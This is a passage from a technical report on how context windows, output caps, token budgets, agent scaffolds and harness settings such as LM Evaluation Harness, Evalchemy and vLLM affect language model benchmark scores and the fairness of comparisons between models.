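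Models sometimes reject prompts that are shorter than their advertised context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service consistently returned errors for 320,000-token prompts to GPT-5.4-mini, which has a disclosed window of 400,000 tokens. A separate input limit may be the cause. For the earlier GPT-5, Chen and colleagues list limits of 272,000 input tokens and 128,000 output tokens, which total 400,000.

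### Scoring by probability

Some benchmarks use the probability a model assigns to each token in a supplied text, without having it generate any text. The software can compare the probabilities of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, or compute perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the text, on a long document. No output cap applies, but the context window can still affect the score because each prediction can only draw on text inside it.

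For a text of t tokens, x₁ to x_t, perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

The term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token, given everything before it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

If a text is longer than a model's context window, the model cannot read everything that comes before the later tokens. The quickest solution is to split the text into windows and score each separately, but the model then starts every window with no context. *Guide*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, illustrates this with a window of six tokens and the sentence "Hugging Face is a startup based in New York City and Paris". If each word were one token, the second window would start at "in", and the model would have to predict "New York City"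 without knowing that the sentence was about a company.

Overlapping windows reduce the problem. The software moves the window forward by less than its full length and scores only the tokens it has not scored yet, using the rest as context. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using GPT-2, a 2019 model with a 1,024-token window, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

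| | Separate windows | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved each time | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Least context for a scored token, after the first window | 0 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Average context, after the first window | about 512 tokens | about 768 tokens |
| Perplexity | 19.44 | 16.44 |

The model and the text are the same in both columns. With overlapping windows, the model gave each actual token about 18% more probability on average (19.44 / 16.44 = 1.18), but it had to process about twice as many windows. Moving the window one token at a time would give the most context but require a separate pass for every token.

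OpenAI's GPT-2 paper reported a perplexity of 19.93, close to the result with separate windows. Comparing that figure with a new model's score from overlapping windows could make a difference in method look like progress. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token, so Hugging Face advises accounting for tokenization when comparing models.

Context windows have grown a thousandfold since then. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's windows doubled with each generation up to GPT-4, then jumped to around 100,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo, and that recent models from several developers reach a million or more. Most documents now fit in a single window, but an evaluator who splits them into short pieces to save memory recreates the old problem.

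### Agents that run out of window

An agent is a model that works on a task in steps. At each step, it runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. In the simplest design, every command and result stays in the prompt for all later steps. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 3,000 per step would fill a 200,000-token window after 65 steps. If it also printed a 60,000-token file, the window would have room for 20 fewer steps. The length of the prompt depends on what the agent does, so the benchmark's designers cannot fix it in advance.

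*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 178 requests from real users of a scientific agent service. Every model had the same tools, and the software did not retry failed runs. Three language models scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits.

Brueckner and colleagues report that 224 runs hit a context-window limit, with an average score of 2.22. A broader group of 258 truncated runs averaged 2.18, compared with 6.73 for the untruncated runs. A majority of the judges considered 47.8% of the untruncated runs fully successful, but none of the truncated ones.

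| Model | Advertised window | Truncated runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 | 0.0% | 8.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,000,000 | 3.9% | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,050,000 | 1.7% | 7.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,048,576 | 2.8% | 7.17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 500,000 | 11.2% | 6.96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,048,576 | 0.0% | 5.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,048,576 | 52.8% | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 7.9% | 3.86 |
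| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 512,288 | 64.6% | 2.78 |

Muse Spark and Nemotron, which both scored badly, account for 209 of the 258 truncated runs (81%). Brueckner and colleagues argue that window size does not explain this pattern. Muse Spark was truncated in more than half of its runs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has the same window size, was never truncated. Gemma has the smallest window but was truncated less often than Grok.

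They attribute this to some models using up the window faster. The judges noted unproductive, repeated tool use in 30.5% of their assessments of Muse Spark, compared with 5.1% overall, and 26% of its tool calls failed. The explanation fits Nemotron less well. It was truncated more often, but the judges noted the same problem in only 11.4% of its assessments. Gemma's rate may be low just because it did very little, as its median run had a single tool call.

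Some of the 224 runs may not have filled the window. The results list the reason they ended only as "length", which can also mean that a single response hit its output cap. Half of Nemotron's runs took seven turns or fewer, and since only 63 of its 178 runs were not truncated, at least 26 of the truncated ones must have been that short. Filling a window of 512,288 tokens in seven turns takes about 73,000 tokens per turn. Large attachments or web pages could add that many, but these runs may instead have hit the cap on a single response.

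Either way, Brueckner and colleagues are right to warn against leaving out truncated runs, because that would raise the scores of the weakest models most. Suppose each model's truncated runs scored the overall average of 2.18. Dropping them would lift Muse Spark from 4.27 to about 6.6, above Gemini 3.6 Flash at 5.84, while GPT-5.6 Sol would gain nothing. This is the same bias as in completed-only accuracy, but it is larger here because the truncation rates differ more.

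The gap between 2.18 and 6.73 does not measure how much truncation lowered scores, though. A stuck agent tends to keep going until something stops it, so many of these runs might have failed however large the context window was. Within seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower.

### Token budgets for a whole run

Evaluators can also limit an agent's total tokens across all its steps. This budget can run out long before the context window fills, because each step usually processes the whole history again. If every call includes a 120,000-token document, 25 calls use 3 million input tokens, even though no single prompt comes near a million.

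Failing runs tend to reach a token budget before successful ones do. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tested whether agents could get published research software running, failed runs used more tokens than successful ones for every model.

| Agent | Solved runs, mean tokens | Failed runs, mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.63M | 2.69M |
| DeepSeek | 1.84M | 2.36M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.49M | 2.94M |
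| Grok | 0.42M | 0.80M |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.45M | 0.66M |

A budget of 2 million tokens would cut short the average failed run by Gemini 3.1 Pro but not its average solved run, so its score might fall by much less than the share of runs stopped. The averages also differ a lot between agents. A budget of 1 million tokens would be ample for a typical solved run by Grok but too small for a typical one by DeepSeek.

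*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether a token budget was lowering agents' scores. The agents had to turn a model's abilities into something cheap and reusable, which the researchers then compared with the model answering by itself. Many runs exhausted their budget of 5 million tokens, so the researchers repeated those runs without the limit. Some agents improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 results were still clearly below the model's, compared with 48 before, so the budget had affected individual scores but had not caused the main finding.

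### The software around the model

The software around an agent, often called a scaffold, controls what goes into the prompt at each step. It may include a whole document or store it as a file for the model to search. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. It tested five models on four tasks with long inputs, most of them 100,000 tokens or more, and allowed 3 million tokens per problem.

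In the "direct" condition, the model received the whole input at once. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent gave it files and a command line. RLM let it split the input and pass the pieces to further model calls, and ReAct gave it search tools that match text by meaning. The table shows average accuracy over the four tasks, in percent.

| Model | Direct | RLM | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
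| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 53.5 | 40.5 | 68.0 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 38.0 | 42.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads GLM-5.3 by 50.5 points when both read the input directly and by 2.5 points when both use OpenCode. On one task, which asks for every person in a set of documents who meets several conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 58% to 0% with direct reading, but GLM-5.3 leads 66% to 42% with mini-swe-agent.

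No scaffold was best on every task. Another task was to find 15 memos, out of 700, that contradicted the others. GPT-5.6 Sol got 44% of these problems right by reading the memos directly. With mini-swe-agent it got 100%, because it collected the facts into a table and checked them with a short program. With OpenCode it often reread the memos instead, and got 10%.

Pham and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat the model and its scaffold as one system. Their results support this, since a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol on long inputs" could be anything from 40.5% to 68%, depending on the scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B's zeros with direct reading are harder to interpret, because the tasks may have been too difficult for it or its responses may have hit a limit.

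### Summarising the history

Many agents now avoid filling the window by compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a short summary and continues from there. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs and says it usually starts well before the window is full, because models often get worse as their prompts grow. An agent that uses compaction may never record reaching the window limit, but the limit still affects what information it keeps.

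In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents lose this way. They limited two models to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks and had them summarise their work whenever they neared the limit. Scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with keeping the full history. They also tried an extreme version that summarised after every action. The table shows two of the benchmarks, which both test work with code and command lines.

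| | Full history | Best limit with summaries | Summary after every action | Median longest prompt, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32K |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27K |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18K |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17K |

The losses are small even in the extreme version, which rarely needed more than 10,000 tokens at once. The gains are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol's best result on SWE-bench Verified came with a 48,000-token limit, where summarising starts at 36,000 tokens, but the median run peaked at 22,000, so at least half of the runs never produced a summary. The column also shows the best of four limits, which favours lucky results.

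Belcak and colleagues used benchmarks with long inputs to compare giving the model the full input with letting it read parts of a file as needed. Reading in parts changed scores by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Opus 4.5's gain may be due only to its context window size, because the window holds 200,000 tokens and several of the benchmarks include inputs of 500,000 tokens or more.

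The quality of the summary also matters. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the same agent model, changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and found a large difference in how many tasks the agent solved. *Lost in Context Compaction* examines how summaries drop side constraints, such as an instruction not to change a certain file. The effect resembles cutting the start of a prompt, except that the lost instruction depends on what the summarising model treats as important.

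A larger window can still help an agent that has other ways to keep notes. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 12 hours on 42 tasks, with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. Both versions could save files and used the same surrounding software. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. This result may not conflict with that of Belcak and colleagues, whose tasks were mostly much shorter and had typical histories that would have fitted in a small window.

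On the full set of 134 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 finished first with 51.3 points and GPT-5.5 second with 48.4. That 2.9-point lead is smaller than Opus 4.8's gain from the larger context window, although the window experiment used a different set of tasks.

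## How evaluation harnesses set and enforce length limits

Many evaluators use a harness, which is software that runs many models on many benchmarks through one interface. A harness makes it easy to give every model the same questions and scoring rule, but it also applies length settings that its users may never look at. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which Verma cites as earlier work on the problem, Biderman and colleagues documented how sensitive scores are to such details.

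### From task file to model call

EleutherAI, a research group, develops a well-known harness called LM Evaluation Harness. It covers more than 60 benchmarks and can run models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, through vLLM or through commercial interfaces that follow OpenAI's format. Each benchmark has a task file with a template for the prompt, the stop strings, other generation settings such as the output cap, and the filters that extract the answer. The pen problem from earlier would pass through the harness roughly like this:

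1. The harness fills in the template with the question and any solved examples.
2. It creates a request with two parts, the prompt and the generation settings.
3. A backend, the part of the harness that runs the model or calls an engine to do so, turns the prompt into tokens, fits them into the context window and starts generation.
4. The backend returns the generated text, and the harness extracts and scores the answer.

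The task file can be the same for every model because the tokenizer and the window matter only at the third step. Each backend therefore needs its own code to fit prompts and responses into the window. The source code of Oumi, a platform for training and evaluating models, lists the file that contains each of the harness's backends, such as `huggingface.py` for Transformers and `vllm_causallms.py` for vLLM.

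For generation, the harness's *LM Base Class* page requires every backend to accept a prompt and settings and return a string. *Custom Model*, the guide to writing a new backend, adds that the model generates until it produces a stop sequence or reaches a maximum length. The returned string doesn't include a stop reason, so the scorer cannot distinguish a finished response from a truncated one. An evaluator who wants the truncation rate can save the responses with the `--log_samples` option and count their tokens afterwards.

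Stop strings can also change how long a response runs. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, another page of the harness's documentation, warns that if a task file puts the line break `'\n'` in single quotes, the stop string becomes a backslash followed by the letter n. The model will probably never write that, so it continues past the line break, perhaps until the cap. With the correct quotes, generation ends after the first line, which can be too early if the task needs several lines of working. That response would not count towards the truncation rate, because its stop reason would be a matched stop string. The page's checklist for unexpected scores covers the type of task, the number of examples, the prompt and the filters, but not the output cap.

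To compute perplexity, the harness splits any text longer than the window into pieces. The example on the base class page uses ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and a window of four. The model predicts tokens 0 to 3 from the first piece and 4 to 7 from the second. For the last two tokens, the harness moves the window back so that it is full, and scores only tokens 8 and 9. According to the page, this maximizes the context for each prediction, but the model still predicts token 4 from token 3 alone. On a long text, the method is closer to the separate windows in the previous section than to the overlapping ones.

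### Which setting decides the cap

Users of LM Evaluation Harness can change length settings in several places. According to its *CLI Reference*, `--model_args` passes settings to the backend when it loads the model, so users would set the context window there. `--gen_kwargs` passes generation settings, including temperature. Users can also keep these options in a configuration file, which command-line options override.

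`--gen_kwargs` presumably also overrides the task file, since the option would have little purpose otherwise, but the reference does not confirm this. An evaluator can check with `--show_config`, which displays the full task configuration after the run. Some benchmarks need a further length setting. RULER, a set of long-context tests, requires `--metadata`, which the example in the reference uses to set a maximum sequence length of 4,096. Because evaluators can choose this length, two reported RULER scores may come from tests of very different lengths.

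Judging from the code on the base class page, an evaluator who reruns a benchmark with a larger context window but the same cache could get the old responses back. With `--use_cache`, the harness stores responses and reuses them when a request is repeated. The code identifies a request by its type, prompt and generation settings. Changing the output cap in those settings therefore creates a new request, but changing the context window does not, because the window belongs to the backend.

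If neither the user nor the task file sets an output cap, the backend has to supply one. Huawei (2024) wrote a backend for its own model software in which the property for the output cap returns 256. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, which documents a service that runs the harness, also uses 256 in its example for GSM8K with step-by-step answers. Users tend to copy examples, and copying this one could lower scores, since a cap of 256 lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the same problems in experiments by Verma and by Nie and colleagues. Verma warns against inheriting a cap from a harness without measuring its effect.

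Other harnesses put the settings elsewhere. According to Hugging Face's *Model Configs*, users of the company's lighteval harness set `max_new_tokens` in the model's arguments or in a file that describes the model. Both `max_new_tokens` and `truncate_prompt` default to `None`, so the output limit has to come from somewhere else unless the user supplies it. OpenCompass uses `max_out_len` to cap the output and `max_seq_len` to limit the whole sequence, and the benchmark's configuration usually includes a preset output cap.

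| Software | Where the user or benchmark sets the output cap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Task file or `--gen_kwargs` | Varies by task; otherwise the backend's default |
| lighteval | Model arguments or model file | None by default |
| OpenCompass | Benchmark or model configuration | Varies by benchmark |
| Evalchemy | Benchmark default or `--max_tokens` | 32,768 for MATH500 |
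| NVIDIA's service | Job configuration | 256 in its GSM8K example |

Aleph Alpha's *Model Arguments* describes a setting that scales token limits to how much text each model's tokenizer fits into a token.

Evaluators can overlook a window setting. One OpenCompass user ran a long-document test on ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a model made for contexts of about 32,000 tokens, with `max_seq_len` at 4,096 and `max_out_len` at 512. The scores differed from the documented ones by about 20 points. A reply recommended raising `max_seq_len` to 32,768 or more if possible. Losing most of each document could easily explain a 20-point difference, but the recommendation alone does not establish that this was the cause.

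A cap has no effect if its parameter name is wrong. A user on vLLM's forum whose responses kept stopping early had written `max_token` instead of `max_tokens` (*Output truncated without reason*).

### When the answer's room comes out of the prompt

Evalchemy, a harness that uses the backends of LM Evaluation Harness, has a default output cap of 32,768 tokens for MATH500. In *vLLM backend crashes with "please provide at least one prompt"*, Ali-Elganzory reported that the vLLM backend crashed when Evalchemy ran this benchmark on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token context window. The same evaluation ran with the Hugging Face backend.

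Ali-Elganzory traced the crash to how the vLLM backend divides the window. It sets aside the full output cap and gives the prompt whatever is left:

room for prompt = context window − output cap

Here that is 4,096 − 32,768 = −28,672, so the backend cut the prompt to nothing and vLLM rejected the empty prompt. Six other benchmarks also failed with their default settings: AIME24, AIME25, AMC23, LiveCodeBench, GPQADiamond and JEEBench.

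This reverses the rule from the start of the report, under which the prompt keeps its full length and the response gets the rest. The crash made the problem obvious, but truncation can also happen without an error. With a cap of 3,996, the same backend would leave 100 tokens for the prompt, so a 200-token problem would lose half its text and the model would answer what remained. According to another forum thread, *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, vLLM's own truncation setting keeps the last tokens of a prompt. If the backend does the same, the model would get only the end of the problem.

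Ali-Elganzory (2026), in *Fix vLLM crash when max_gen_toks exceeds model context window*, proposed calculating a separate output cap for each prompt:

cap used = min(requested cap, max(1, context window − prompt length − 16))

The 16 tokens are a safety margin for special tokens and small differences in tokenization. When the backend subtracts this reduced cap from the window, the space left for the prompt is its length plus 16 tokens, so the whole prompt fits. The software also logs a warning whenever it lowers a cap.

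The table applies both rules to a 4,096-token window. The 3,200-token prompt is the one with four worked examples from the previous section.

| Prompt | Requested cap | Prompt kept, old rule | Room for output, old rule | Prompt kept, proposed rule | Room for output, proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32,768 | 0 (crash) | none | 200 | 3,880 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 100 | 3,996 | 200 | 3,880 |
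| 1,000 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,048 |
| 3,200 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3,200 | 880 |
| 5,000 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,095 | 1 |

The proposal is an improvement in most cases, because a model can hardly answer a question that was cut from its prompt. But the window is still the same size, so in the fourth row the model now sees all four examples and has less than half the requested room for its answer. A model with a 32,768-token window would get both the full prompt and the full 2,048 tokens, so the smaller window is a disadvantage under either rule. Evaluators are more likely to notice that disadvantage under the new rule, because it truncates responses rather than the prompt.

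The last row covers prompts longer than the window. When a reviewer of the proposal asked about this case, Ali-Elganzory replied that the cap would then be one token and the prompt would still be cut to fit. A one-token response will nearly always score zero on a mathematics problem, so refusing the request would be clearer.

With the original settings, an evaluator would have had no score from the vLLM backend and a possibly unreliable one from the Hugging Face backend, even though the latter's run succeeded. A later change to the proposal applies the reduced cap to both backends. In it, Ali-Elganzory notes that Transformers does not fail when the prompt and the cap together exceed the window, but that its behaviour is "rather undefined or degraded". The proposal changes only Evalchemy's code, so it would not help people who use the vLLM backend directly from LM Evaluation Harness.

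### Engines that run under the same limits

The Evalchemy fault raises the question of how much of the difference between engines comes from their length settings. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open-weight models on four benchmarks with five inference engines, using Transformers as a reference. It kept the model weights, prompts, hardware and numerical precision the same across engines and used greedy decoding. The largest spread was 16.6 points, on GSM8K with the 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, an engine for running models on one's own computer.

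Length defaults cannot explain this, because Pape and colleagues set the limits themselves. They capped output at 2,048 tokens in a 4,096-token window for ordinary models, and at 32,768 tokens in a 34,816-token window for reasoning models. Even if an engine reserves the full cap for output, both settings leave 2,048 tokens for the prompt, which is more than enough for a typical GSM8K problem.

The researchers found two other defaults behind much of the gap. Ollama added a start-of-text marker even though they had already formatted the prompt, and LMDeploy did the same for this model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This can hurt performance in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat numbers and symbols.

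| Engine | Score as first run | Extra marker removed | Repetition penalty turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Each column shows the effect of a single change. Ollama's two gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap. The remaining differences between engines come from sources such as rounding and how an engine breaks ties between tokens. On GPQA Diamond, removing these sources one at a time raised or lowered scores by up to 3.5 points.

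An engine can still change how often a model hits the cap. On GPQA Diamond, Ollama's responses from the same distilled model averaged over 9,000 tokens fewer than the reference responses, although both had a cap of 32,768 tokens. Pape and colleagues mention that greedy decoding can make this model repeat itself. The repetition penalty may have broken some loops that would otherwise have run to the cap. If so, the two engines truncated responses at quite different rates under the same limit. The model scored lower with Ollama (27.27%) than with Transformers (33.33%).

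These effects rarely changed the order of the models. In 19 of 20 comparisons, each between one engine and Transformers on one benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order. The exception was GPQA Diamond with LMDeploy, where the distilled model moved ahead of Qwen3 4B by half a point, or one question.

### What the lengths in published results explain

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared how developers had evaluated 21 open-weight reasoning models on AIME 2024. The sequence length was 32,768 tokens for 17 of the models, around 3,000 for three, and not stated for one. The three models with the shorter length are all further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family that Hochlehnert and colleagues themselves limited to 4,096 tokens because of its architecture. Most of the variation in length therefore comes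 from which model the developers started with.

The settings differed much more in other ways. The developers used at least seven evaluation frameworks as well as their own code, with temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 attempts per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied these and other factors on a set of small models.

| What changed | Variation in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023 |
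| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p (how many of the likeliest tokens the model samples from) | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Harness, for one of two models | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

They also varied the output cap for DeepScaleR-1.5B and the 1.5B and 7B models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Lower caps reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on the model and the benchmark, and they describe the models as extremely sensitive to the limit. They plot the losses but give no figures in the text, so the size of the drop is less clear than its direction. Nearly all responses close to their usual limit of 32,768 tokens were wrong, so even that cap may have lowered some models' scores by a few points.

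Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model in both lighteval and Evalchemy, with the same hardware, decoding settings and seeds. The distilled 1.5B model scored 26.6% in both. S1.1-7B, a model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in Evalchemy. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the 1–2 points by which they say harnesses generally differ.

The 4.5-point gap could easily be noise. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each score averages three runs, so the gap amounts to 4 attempts out of 90. In a later evaluation with ten runs in lighteval, the same model averaged 19.0%, between the two scores, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. There is also no reason to attribute the gap to the length limit, since the decoding settings were the same.

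Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models in lighteval with a limit of 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for the models based on Qwen2.5-Math. Several reported gains shrank or vanished. The Open-RS developers, for example, had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks for three models they made by further training the distilled 1.5B model. In the new runs on AIME 2024, these models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and the original model scored 28.7%. The standard deviations were about 5 to 8 points, so these differences are too small to show an improvement.

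Open-RS's developers had also used 32,768 tokens and the same harness, so a change in length did not cause this result. Seeds, prompts, hardware and the score they used for the original model are all possible causes, and the re-evaluation does not separate them. For the three models with short published limits, the length did change, from around 3,000 to 4,096 tokens, but other settings may have changed too, so those results cannot isolate the effect of length either.

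The re-evaluation puts models with very different token limits in one table. On AIME 2024, the distilled 7B model scored 52.3% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 15.7% with a limit of 4,096. Some of that gap may be due to the eightfold difference in limits. The comparison still fairly measures what each model can do within its own design limits.

The effect of a length setting depends on the harness. In experiments that varied one factor at a time, Hochlehnert and colleagues set both the context window and the output cap to 32,768 tokens, which worked in lighteval with vLLM. Under the rule that Ali-Elganzory found in the other harness's vLLM backend, the same settings would leave no room for a prompt.

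### What a shared harness makes equal

Two evaluators who use the same harness version and task file start from the same questions, examples, stop strings and answer filters, which removes one source of disagreement. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports on a comparison of four benchmark libraries, which had different prompts and default temperatures. One model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

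Length limits are harder to make equal, because a task file can fix a number without fixing its effect.

| The same for every model | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Its length in tokens, and how much of it fits in the window |
| Number in the output cap | How much text it allows, and whether the window or the provider lowers it |
| Stop strings | Whether a model writes one before it has finished |
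| Filter that extracts the answer | Whether the answer comes before the cutoff |

A shared harness also has to handle the reasoning that reasoning models produce. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), users have been able since July 2025 to specify the marker that ends a model's reasoning, so that the harness can strip the reasoning from the response. This keeps the extractor from mistaking a number in the reasoning for the answer, but it doesn't leave more room for the answer, because the model has already generated those tokens.

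The backend also has to match, and papers often don't name it. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the backend. Of the papers whose GitHub code the researchers could inspect, almost a third did not list the software versions needed to run it. Readers of such papers may know the harness and output cap but not whether a long prompt would have shortened the answer, had its beginning cut off or stopped the run.

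## Choosing length limits for a fair comparison

To set length limits, evaluators can give every model the same cap, set each model's cap to the maximum it supports, raise each model's cap until its score stops changing, or report scores at several caps. They can also compare models at equal cost or time instead of equal tokens. The right choice depends on whether the comparison is meant to measure ability with ample tokens, performance within a product's limits, or efficiency.

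### One cap for every model

A shared cap is simple to state and repeat, and it rules out the objection that one model won because the evaluator allowed it more tokens. Some caps have become conventions, such as the 32,768 tokens that most developers in Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey used. But a shared cap can cut off one model far more often than another, enough to change which model ranks first.

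Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with consistent settings across models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, models can run Python code before they submit an answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens, counting both input and output. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message. The prompt states both limits, so the model can plan around them and is less likely to run out of tokens before submitting an answer. The score then partly reflects how well a model manages its token budget.

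Even a million tokens may be too few. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with token budgets well above the usual ones. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The table shows the average gain from the extra tokens, measured from the highest published limit where published limits vary.

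| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1M | 10M | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | +0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16K | 10M | +0.3 |

These gains overstate the effect of raising the cap alone. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer earned full credit on every benchmark except HealthBench, which gives partial credit. On FrontierMath, later submissions added 6.4 points to the first submission's score, so part of the 11.7-point gain may come from extra tries.

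The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier on FrontierMath as budgets grew, while later models generally kept improving. A low shared cap can therefore make progress between generations look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues still favour comparing generations at matched budgets, over a wide range that includes large ones.

Two shared caps with the same number can also differ in which tokens they count. For a separate set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of one million output tokens, with the history summarised when necessary. Prompts and tool results don't count, so a model can generate more tokens than it could under a one-million-token cap that includes them.

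### Each model's own maximum

A cap below a model's own maximum output length can hide ability that customers could use, which is the case for testing each model at its maximum. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests and ranks models, follows this policy for reasoning models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each one the highest output limit its developer discloses. Other models get 16,384 tokens, or less if their context window or maximum output is smaller.

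One weakness is that developers partly control the test conditions. If a developer doubled a model's maximum output, its score could rise without any change to the model. The limit also depends on how the evaluator classifies the model. An instruct model that reasons at length in its ordinary output, like those Marie described, would get only 16,384 tokens if the evaluator classed it as non-reasoning.

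For agents, Artificial Analysis instead gives every model the same limit on turns. The limit is 500 turns per task in AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects, and 50 in AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business software. Turns vary in length, so a model that does more in each turn gets more done within the same limit. For speed tests, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* caps output at 65,536 tokens, or 128,000 for services that often produce longer reasoning, unless the service's own limit is lower.

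*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) capped each model's output at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's own maximum if that was smaller. It asked 26 models to write texts of specified lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese. The full cap allows eight tokens for each word of the longest target, which should leave plenty of room for reasoning as well.

Truncation would be especially damaging here because length is what the benchmark measures. When the target is an exact length, a text that is too short scores:

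score = 100 × e^(5 × d)

Here d is the shortfall as a negative fraction of the target length. A text cut off at half its target length has d = −0.5 and scores 8.2 out of 100, the same score it would get if the model had stopped there by itself.

Zhang and colleagues chose the longest target to match the smallest maximum output among the models. If they counted each word as one token, the model with that maximum could not have reached the target in English, where a word averages more than one token. They also found that almost no model could write as much as its developer claimed, so a model may still be unable to write up to its advertised maximum when the cap is set there.

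Separate limits for each system are easier to defend when the systems work in very different ways. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared simple retrieval systems, search agents, agents with a command line and ChatGPT's agent mode on *HippoCamp*, a benchmark of 581 questions about the personal files of three simulated computer users. They rejected a "single artificial budget" and gave each system a limit on steps or tokens suited to its method, with no time limit.

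A system that searches once and answers in a single pass would gain little from a budget designed for an agent. ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, often took 10–15 minutes per question, and it answered 62.8% of the factual questions correctly, against 30.2% for standard retrieval. These scores help someone choose between the two systems as they are, but they do not show how much of the gap comes from the extra work. Even with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a search agent scored 38.7% and a command-line agent 23.3%. The method, tools and budget could all have contributed to that difference.

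### Equal tokens are not equal text

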